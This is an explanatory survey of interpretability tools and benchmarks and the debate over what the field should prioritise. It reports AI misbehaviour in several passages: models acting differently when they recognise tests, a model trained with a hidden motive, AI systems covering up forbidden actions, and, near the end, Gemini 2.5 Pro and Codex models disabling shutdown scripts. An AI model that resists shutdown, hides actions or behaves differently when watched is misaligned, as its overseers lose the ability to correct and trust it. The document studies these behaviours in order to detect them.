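Each of these studies used its own tasks, which makes it hard to compare methods. Two shared benchmarks are meant to fix this. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues launched SAEBench on Neuronpedia in December 2024. Bloom, Chanin, Lin and other builders of several earlier tools took part.

SAEBench ranks SAEs on eight measures. Some assess the SAE itself, such as how well it reconstructs activations and how much feature absorption it shows, while others test practical uses, such as probing with a few features or making a model forget hazardous knowledge. The forgetting test comes from a 2024 study in which SAEs did worse than other methods, and researchers can now use it to measure progress since that result. The team also released more than 200 SAEs, which Kantamneni and colleagues used to compare eight designs.

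SAEBench's main finding is that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse than some rivals, but do much better on tests of whether features separate concepts cleanly. A developer who judged designs by reconstruction alone could therefore reject the better one. A high rank means only that an SAE is better than other SAEs, so it doesn't show that anyone should use one instead of a probe.

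MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, compares SAEs with other methods. One of its two rankings is for methods that find circuits, and its tasks include the indirect-object task that many newcomers had studied by hand. The other is for methods that locate a variable inside a model, such as the carried digit in an addition. A method scores well in this ranking if changing the part it identifies changes the model's answer in the way the variable should. The best performer was a method that learns its directions from labelled examples, and SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

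## Laboratories release circuit tracing and activation-to-text tools

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't show how the features in one layer lead to those in the next, or to the model's answer. Anthropic developed a method for tracing these steps in its own models, and later two methods for turning activations into words. It released code for all three, which outsiders could run on open models. In 2021, the company had described Garcon, its internal tool for reading activations, without releasing the code.

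*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the tracing method on 27 March 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced public code nine weeks later, on 29 May. The later methods reached outsiders faster. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a way to translate activations into English, and code, trained models and a demo came out the same day. According to *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026), the Jacobian lens, which gets words out of an activation with less computation, followed on 6 July 2026. Neuronpedia announced a browser version four days later.

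### How circuit-tracer builds a graph

Michael Hanna, who had led the 2023 greater-than study, and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the released library, circuit-tracer, while on a fellowship at Anthropic. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier free software for this kind of work had not gone beyond models of 2 billion parameters and required users to build a dataset first. With circuit-tracer, the user supplies one prompt and gets back an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on that prompt.

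The software first replaces each MLP layer with a transcoder that imitates it. Ameisen and colleagues preferred cross-layer transcoders. Each of their features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can replace a chain of near-identical ones. This makes graphs shorter but transcoders very large. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, a feature in the first layer needs 26 decoder vectors and a feature in the last needs one, an average of 13.5. A released set for this model has 2.5 million features. If they are spread evenly over the layers, and each also has one encoder vector of 2,304 numbers, the total is:

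2,500,000 × 2,304 × (1 + 13.5) ≈ 84 billion parameters

That is more than 30 times the size of the model. By default, circuit-tracer leaves the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed.

The software then runs the original model and records how much each attention head attends to each token and what normalisation divides by. It holds these numbers fixed from then on. Wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, it adds the difference as an error node. With these corrections, the rebuilt model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is therefore a simple product:

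direct effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

The weight combines the effects along every route between the two features that doesn't pass through a third, including routes through attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of these direct effects from earlier features. If three earlier features contribute 2, 1 and −0.5, its input is 2.5, and it is active if that exceeds its threshold. One backward pass, the computation used to find gradients in training, gives all the direct effects on one feature, whereas switching off the earlier features one at a time would take a separate run for each.

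Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the software keeps only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, it converts each node's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1 and multiplies the shares along every route to the output. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets half its input from a "Texas" feature, which gets 40% of its input from the word "Dallas". That route gives "Dallas" a share of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236.

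The user still has to read the texts that activate each feature, label it, group features that seem to serve the same function, and change their activations to see whether the model responds as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known public example is the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Gemma 2 2B gives "Austin" a probability of 44.1%. The model might associate Dallas directly with Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas. Anthropic had found this intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, and Hanna and colleagues looked for it in Gemma.

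The researchers found a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" in Gemma. In a graph they released for a similarly worded prompt, the label "Texas" covers six features at the word "Dallas", in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. Gemma's graphs also contain shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skip "Texas".

For the test, the researchers traced a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, and found features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt and, in layers 16 to 21, multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The most likely next word became "Sacramento", at 30.3%, and "Austin" fell to 8.7%.

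This is good evidence that the features represent a state and that a later step uses it to find the capital. If the California features had only promoted words associated with California, the model could as easily have answered "California" or "Oakland". But the changes were large, so they don't show how much the undisturbed model relies on the Texas step rather than the shortcuts. Turning off the Texas features without adding anything would test that better. Ferrando and colleagues' study of familiar names also suggests changing random features by the same amount as a control.

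Anyone can repeat the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, either on Neuronpedia, which draws a graph in a few seconds, or by running the library in a free Colab notebook. Larger models need a GPU with up to 40 GB of memory. In late 2025, ready-made transcoders were available for Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but only the Llama and Gemma models had cross-layer transcoders.

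Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, counted almost 5,000 graphs on the website two weeks after the release. Growth then slowed, and the total had just passed 7,000 by early August, so many of the first users were probably just trying the site out.

### What a graph leaves out, and the work of reading it

Error nodes have no inputs, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past one. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the words of the prompt rather than from error nodes. On one example prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61 and ordinary per-layer ones scored 0.37. The first release of circuit-tracer supported only per-layer transcoders, so its early users probably worked with less complete graphs.

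Without the error corrections, a small 18-layer model running on the best cross-layer transcoders made the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. The errors are worst on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled words and capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled part was an error node. The graph could not show why Claude refused, although explaining how models handle such prompts is one of the main reasons to study the models.

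Because the method holds attention fixed, it also can't explain why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model's "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that an induction head attended there because the word before it was also "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had explained this mechanism in toy models in 2021, so the newer method is a step backwards in this respect. OpenMOSS, the team behind Llama Scope, has since built a version that includes attention, which Neuronpedia added for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026.

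Reading a graph takes far longer than making one. Anthropic estimated when it introduced the method that each circuit took a few hours of human effort to understand, even for prompts of only tens of words. One person working full-time, at three hours per graph, would need about ten years to read the 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

Labelling mistakes are the most likely source of a convincing but false explanation. Ameisen and colleagues made "numerous mistakes" even with addition. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to sums where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They thought it responded to answers ending in 5, because a 5 came next in its example texts. They discovered the error by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. No comparable complete list of inputs exists for a feature labelled "harmful request" or "deception", so a similar mistake there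 could easily go unnoticed.

An intervention may not reveal that a feature is mislabeled. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. This can confirm that a group matters, but not that each feature's label is correct. When they compared the rebuilt model with the original more systematically, a change had roughly the same effect in both models one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

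### The joint review of August 2025

By the summer, several organisations had their own versions of the method, including a library released by EleutherAI and one that Goodfire built for internal use. In August, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode reviewed the results. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the review together with open cross-layer transcoders, more than four months after the original paper. The review isn't independent, because the method's inventors helped to write it, but a simple coding error is unlikely to explain results shared across separate software.

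The replications reproduced many of the original findings and turned up some new ones. For example, Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where a clause ends. These matter for an ambiguous fragment like "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence. The reviewers acknowledged, however, that behaviours and mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

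Goodfire's study of GPT-2 is more revealing because people had already studied the same behaviour by other methods. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", its graph contained features that were active only for start years ending in numbers close to 11 and promoted larger numbers. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the start year, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The 2023 greater-than study had described a more general mechanism, in which the later MLPs raise the probability of later years. Both descriptions may be partly right, but the reviewers thought the narrow features probably resulted from how sparse transcoders are trained.

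The reviewers found the same problem with addition. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show lookup tables, with separate features for particular combinations of numbers. The reviewers concluded that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. They also stressed that each graph explains only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how the model adds numbers in general.

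The review tested several transcoder designs on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave the best graphs. Skip transcoders imitated the MLPs more accurately than ordinary ones but didn't produce better replacement scores, though they had some advantage on Llama 3.2 1B. Google included many skip transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 four months later, but they may be no better than ordinary ones for tracing circuits.

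Transcoders may be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, although Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that neurons gave clearly worse graphs than transcoders. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. If this holds for other tasks, researchers could trace circuits in any open model without first training billions of extra parameters.

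### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid dictionaries of features altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to produce the original activation. (Subhash Kantamneni had also led the MIT tests of SAE probes.)

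Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training rewards the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor can recover it:

reward = −|original activation − reconstructed activation|²

Untrained copies write nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the preceding text. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Training with the reward raised this to between 60 and 80%.

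Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA texts mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

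In another test, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a model trained to have one. Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. This is a real improvement on a hard task, but the agent still failed most of the time.

The texts often contain made-up claims. Given a couplet about a carrot, one NLA generated a false claim that the preceding text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than specific details, and that statements repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false statements did not fall noticeably during training. Readers can check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they have no similar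 way to check claims about what the model is thinking, and the false ones read as fluently as the true ones.

The reward doesn't rule out this kind of error. A text has to lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation, and a good guess about the subject may be nearly enough for that, even with several invented details. Deleting a true statement worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual statements were true. The researchers found little sign of a hidden code, since rewording the texts or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction.

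Researchers can also test a text by editing it. The text with the invented white jacket also indicated that Claude planned to end the couplet on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with the related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the couplet on a different word about half the time, usually "mouse" or "house". The experiment supports the claim about the plan but did not test the other claims in the same text.

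Anthropic released natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for four open models. According to a comment in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these are Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced that Neuronpedia would host the NLAs for the two largest models. By default, each user can make 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each. Usage is limited because of the compute required, since the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens about each token it examines.

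Lin and Chanin, who were outside Anthropic, soon found a use that Anthropic had not announced. They gave a verbalizer the direction of an SAE feature instead of an activation, and it sometimes wrote a sensible label. They warned that the test was unscientific and that they had "no idea why this (sometimes) works". They also tried scoring existing labels with the reconstructor, but the scores were almost always very bad. They asked contributors for new NLAs and a benchmark that would be hard to game, among other things. By July, the site had a smaller NLA for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

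### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, requires no second model. It builds on the logit lens, an older method that takes the residual stream partway through the model and converts it to word scores as if it were already the final stream. The result can be gibberish in early layers, because the model may represent things differently there. The J-lens first applies a correction that estimates how each part of the stream at that layer usually affects the final stream. *jspace-lenses*, a set of lenses from an outside replication, gives the formula in this form:

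J = average of (change in the final stream ÷ change in the stream at this layer)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J × h))

Here *h* is the stream at the chosen layer, *W* is the matrix the model uses to score words, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The average covers many prompts and includes effects on later tokens. If a small increase in one coordinate of *h* produces, on average, twice that increase in a coordinate of the final stream, the matching entry in *J* is 2. For Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's *J* has 4,096 by 4,096 entries, and 1,000 prompts were enough to calculate it.

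Anthropic used the lens to argue that language models hold a small, changing set of unspoken words for the concepts they are reasoning with. The company compared this to a "global workspace", an idea from theories of consciousness, and the comparison drew a good deal of press coverage. *J-Space* (2026), a sceptical guide for general readers, places Anthropic's claim in a line of earlier claims about reading models' minds.

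The method takes little compute, so outsiders could easily try it. *JLence* reimplements it in a few hundred lines of code and runs on a Mac with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for several models, calculated with Anthropic's library. *Anthropic's J-Lens* measured the computational overhead of monitoring a model with the lens as it writes, and found it negligible if the lens checks only a small set of words. In October, Neuronpedia announced an improved version, the J++ Lens, and a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab.

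*J-Lens*, which reports a failed replication on GPT-2, is the best-documented challenge so far. The logit lens outperformed the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the two lenses' ranks were 220 and 221. More data and different settings didn't change the result. This is evidence against a general claim that the correction makes early layers easier to read. It is weaker evidence about larger models, since GPT-2 may do little of the unspoken reasoning that the lens is supposed to reveal.

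A J-lens can mislead even though it can't invent a sentence. The formula ranks words for any vector, including a random one, and a reader who expects a particular thought can usually find a word near the top that fits. *J* is also an average over many prompts, so it may be wrong for a particular one. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic had requested, ran tests and regarded the lens as a tool for generating hypotheses, but thought it had not yet proved better than counting words. A sensible minimum is to write down the expected words in advance and run the same search on unrelated prompts.

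### What stays closed

Anthropic released its methods but not Claude's weights, so outsiders can use the tools only on other models. They can read Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Neuronpedia and dispute the labels, but they cannot trace a new prompt through Claude or change a feature and observe the effect.

This matters most for the findings most relevant to safety. According to Anthropic, NLAs indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model hardly ever mentioned this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported the finding by rewriting test questions to look more realistic, which generally lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Outsiders can run the same experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, but a different result there wouldn't show that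 the Claude result was wrong.

Some evidence suggests that findings carry over between open and closed models. The step from Dallas to Texas appears in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B. Both models also have separate features for a concept and for the language of the answer. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed Gemma's Spanish features, it finished a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English. In these cases, the researchers already knew from Claude what to look for. For people who can study only open models, the more important question is whether findings from those models also hold in closed ones.

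The best example of that is probably Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 finding that features for known and unknown names affect whether Gemma 2 refuses to answer. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known names suppress features that represent "can't answer". The models came from different companies and the researchers used different methods, so the resemblance is unlikely to come from a shared tool. The resemblance is only broad, though, and nobody has shown that the details match.

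Some differences grow with model size. Ameisen and colleagues found richer and more abstract features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in their 18-layer model. Their transcoders for Haiku also had a higher reconstruction error, 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the smaller model, despite having three times as many features. A method that works on a small open model may therefore give a less complete picture of a large closed one. To properly estimate how often findings carry over, someone with access to Claude would need to test every result on a list of published findings from open models and publish the failures too.

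## The dispute over what newcomers should work on

By the summer of 2025, anyone with a browser could generate an attribution graph for Gemma 2 in a few seconds, and researchers were arguing in public about whether such work was worth doing. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more interpretability research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

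Critics of the field make two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is that entry has become too easy, so the tools draw people into work that is quick to do but doesn't matter. The remedy would then be fewer or better-prepared entrants. The other is that feedback is too weak, so neither beginners nor experts find out soon enough that a result is wrong or useless. If that is right, the field needs better tests, and keeping newcomers out would not help much.

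### The case that the returns are poor

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has criticised mechanistic interpretability for years. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast rain without tracing every molecule.

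Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind cannot capture everything a leading model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If the explanation did capture everything, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. A short explanation can describe the main patterns, but it leaves out rare cases, where they expect many of the risks to be.

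This is a good argument against hoping for a complete explanation of a large model, but a weaker one against hoping for a short answer to a narrow question. Most of Gemma's weights have nothing to do with the capital of Texas, and Hanna and colleagues could describe the main path from "Dallas" to "Austin" in a sentence.

For evidence, Hendrycks and Hiscott review five lines of research:

- Pictures of what neurons in image classifiers respond to were often too strange to read, unless someone had picked out the clear ones.
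- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
- A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded to other kinds.
- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance.
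- SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should receive fewer resources. The failures they list are real, but a list of failures can't show how much a field has produced. The list also includes saliency maps, which count as mechanistic interpretability only in the broadest sense.

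They recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing circuits. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives. Representation engineering also uses a model's internals, and much of it needs only simple steering directions, which newcomers can already compute with free tools.

### Potts's answer

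Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who helped write AxBench, knows the negative results on SAEs well. He wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025. In it he replies to sceptics in general and doesn't name Hendrycks.

Potts disputes the claim that networks are too complex to explain. He argues that they should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and because they are closed, deterministic systems. He adds that complexity has not made biologists give up. He also disputes the claim that interpretability has not improved AI, and gives examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

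Potts finds it much harder to answer the objection that interpretability hasn't made AI much safer. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step required identifying a circuit in the model. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such testing to start failing as the stakes rise.

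Potts and Hendrycks therefore disagree less than they seem to. Potts has good evidence that studying networks has led to better models, especially since he counts informal analysis as interpretability. Hendrycks cares mainly about safety, and Potts concedes he has no success story there yet. Potts advises the field to do deeper theoretical work, study phenomena that people care about, and depend less on AI safety as its justification.

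### A goal, a test and a two-week limit

Google DeepMind's team responded to similar disappointments by changing how it chose and checked projects. It published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. The eight authors include Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens and the list of 200 open problems, and Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA exercises. Two of the people who had done most to bring newcomers into the field now warned them that "it is easy to do research that doesn't make real progress".

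Their remedy starts with a goal, which they call a North Star. It should be a step towards making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. Most such goals concern future models, so researchers can't test them directly. Instead, they choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

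They then start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering the model or training a probe. They develop a new method only if these fail.

The team also allows exploration without a proxy task, but recommends setting a time limit in advance. It aims for two weeks and accepts that slow experiments may need longer. At the end, researchers look for a way to test what they think they have found. The test can be as simple as predicting what a particular change to the model will do. If they can't find a test, the team recommends at most one extension, also with a time limit.

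The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but this was partly because it recognised that they were tests. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the new strategy, describes the remedy as little more than a subtraction:

direction = activation on "you're in a test" − activation on "you are talking to a real user"

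The goal was to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task was to suppress that behaviour in Sonnet. After researchers subtracted this direction from its activations, Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction, although researchers had hoped they would provide cleaner directions for this kind of concept.

The DeepMind team acknowledges another possible explanation for the result. The direction might contain something related to bad behaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this but considers it important to check. A newcomer repeating the experiment on an open model should at least compare the result with what happens when random directions of the same size are subtracted.

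### What the DeepMind team regrets about 2024

The team writes that it made "significant tactical errors" in its SAE research in 2024. It judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Newer designs improved this measure, but nobody could say how low the error had to be, or what a slightly lower error would let an SAE do. Nanda said in his talk that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

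They learned more when they tested SAEs on practical tasks, where simpler methods usually did better. They mention a partial exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, but simpler methods still did better on English-only data. The team concluded that SAEs were best used for finding things nobody was looking for.

This helps explain why the team released Gemma Scope 2 less than three weeks after publishing the new strategy. The team still saw uses for SAEs but thought they didn't justify so much of the field's effort. It remained enthusiastic about using them to find evidence that a model is scheming, for example, and about infrastructure that would speed up other people's work on proxy tasks. A release also changes which method counts as simple. Training transcoders for every layer of a model is a huge project, but the team says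 that anyone who already has them and can easily generate attribution graphs should treat the graphs as a standard tool.

### The defence of curiosity

David Bau, whose lab at Northeastern University helped create nnsight and NDIF, replied to the DeepMind team at a workshop in December 2025. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability to glassmaking in seventeenth-century Venice. The city's artisans made spectacles, which were very useful, and Galileo showed the Senate that a telescope could spot ships long before the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it is the first intelligence other than our own that people can take apart and inspect. Researchers can use it to study what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no immediate use.

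A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped to settle a major dispute about the solar system. Bau agreed and revised the text. This brings Bau's example closer to DeepMind's advice, because Galileo had an important question and observations that could count for or against an answer. One famous success also can't show how often undirected curiosity succeeds.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected more directly in the comments on the DeepMind post. He argued that researchers can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its effects on the world, and he thinks demanding results within ten years would have steered them away from it. He wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and names mechanistic interpretability as one of the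 few parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team thanks for influencing its thinking, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could determine whether a catastrophe happens.

The DeepMind team accepts that basic science may produce the biggest discoveries, and thinks some researchers should pursue it. But it expects too many people to choose such work because they enjoy it, so it advises the next researcher to be more pragmatic. That advice depends on how people in the field currently divide their time. The team's impression is that most don't take a pragmatic approach, but it admits that it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

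Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet work, explores more freely. One of his MATS projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chat model plays. The researchers experimented for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction that seemed to represent the character, and they could test it in practice by checking whether strengthening it made a model harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project too early. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey can work this way because he has excellent judgement and early access to new models, which most newcomers lack.

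### When the measure replaces the goal

Proxy tasks can also mislead. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a mostly favourable review of the DeepMind strategy, warns about Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team gives its own example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every lie that matters.

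A related objection is that proxy tasks draw researchers away from trying to understand models. Work on a model's internals takes extra time and computing power, but on a proxy task researchers compare it with methods that don't, such as asking the model. They drop projects that don't beat these simpler methods, and nobody gives those projects credit for what they revealed about the model. Over time, researchers may stop asking how the model works and ask only whether a score improved.

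Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, show that a tool can be useful while explaining little about the underlying mechanism. They did better than other tools in an auditing test run by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, but a reader can't trace a sentence in the text back to the part of the activation that prompted it.

The DeepMind team responds that a proxy task can itself test understanding. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and anyone can check whether it does. This answers much of the objection. Induction heads would have passed such a test in 2021, because Elhage and colleagues' account predicted where the heads would attend. Work on them would have had more trouble meeting the team's requirement of a clear link to safety, which the team applies more strictly to toy models.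 According to Potts, induction heads later proved useful in designing new architectures, so applying that requirement strictly could have ruled out one of the field's best findings.

### New evidence for the ambitious side

In November 2026, the company Goodfire argued that reverse engineering might be easier than both its critics and most of its supporters had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, the vision model he had studied with Chris Olah. Its last layer had seemed almost impossible to read, and researchers had blamed superposition, the packing of unrelated features into the same neurons. Cammarata now thinks the main causes were faults in the architecture and weak tools for examining neurons. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same training data and model size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last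 layer are easy to interpret.

In a companion study of language models, Tigges and colleagues found that MLP neurons, too, are sparse and predictable and have short descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, an appreciative but cautious response, testingthewaters (2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. According to testingthewaters, nobody knows whether the findings apply to commercial models whose architectures are secret. The writer also recalls that one of the original reasons for this research was to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations. Descriptions that predict neurons well on ordinary text might fail there.

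Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis. If it is correct, it undermines Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt that networks contain parts people can understand, though an explanation covering billions of readable neurons would still be long. It would also let newcomers study a model's own neurons without first obtaining an SAE.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in safety work. They chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. The study applies the kind of comparison the DeepMind team asks for to an idea from the ambitious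 side.

Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. Someone who only asks the model questions could easily miss the difference, so unlearning is a good example of a safety question where looking inside the model helps. Hendrycks and Hiscott list unlearning among the achievements of representation engineering, though Shone and Dunlap's results don't by themselves show that this version fails.

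### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had long been the main organisation pursuing the ambitious approach. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. It now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science of how models think and generalise.

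One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved outside the laboratory, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it did so. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

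Two leading teams have thus done as Hendrycks recommended and stopped treating complete understanding as their main aim. But Anthropic now considers it more urgent to inspect a model's internals, because reading the model's reasoning, which is easier, is becoming less dependable. This is also a problem for DeepMind's advice to begin with simple methods, since reading the reasoning is often the simplest.

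### What a newcomer could do in a few weeks

The DeepMind team's study of shutdown resistance is probably the best example for someone with little time and no special access. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the problems. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that outsiders could easily do this kind of study on open reasoning models.

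The study also shows why testing one model isn't enough. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. A newcomer could repeat the test on several open models in a week and use the second week to examine the internals of any that still resisted.

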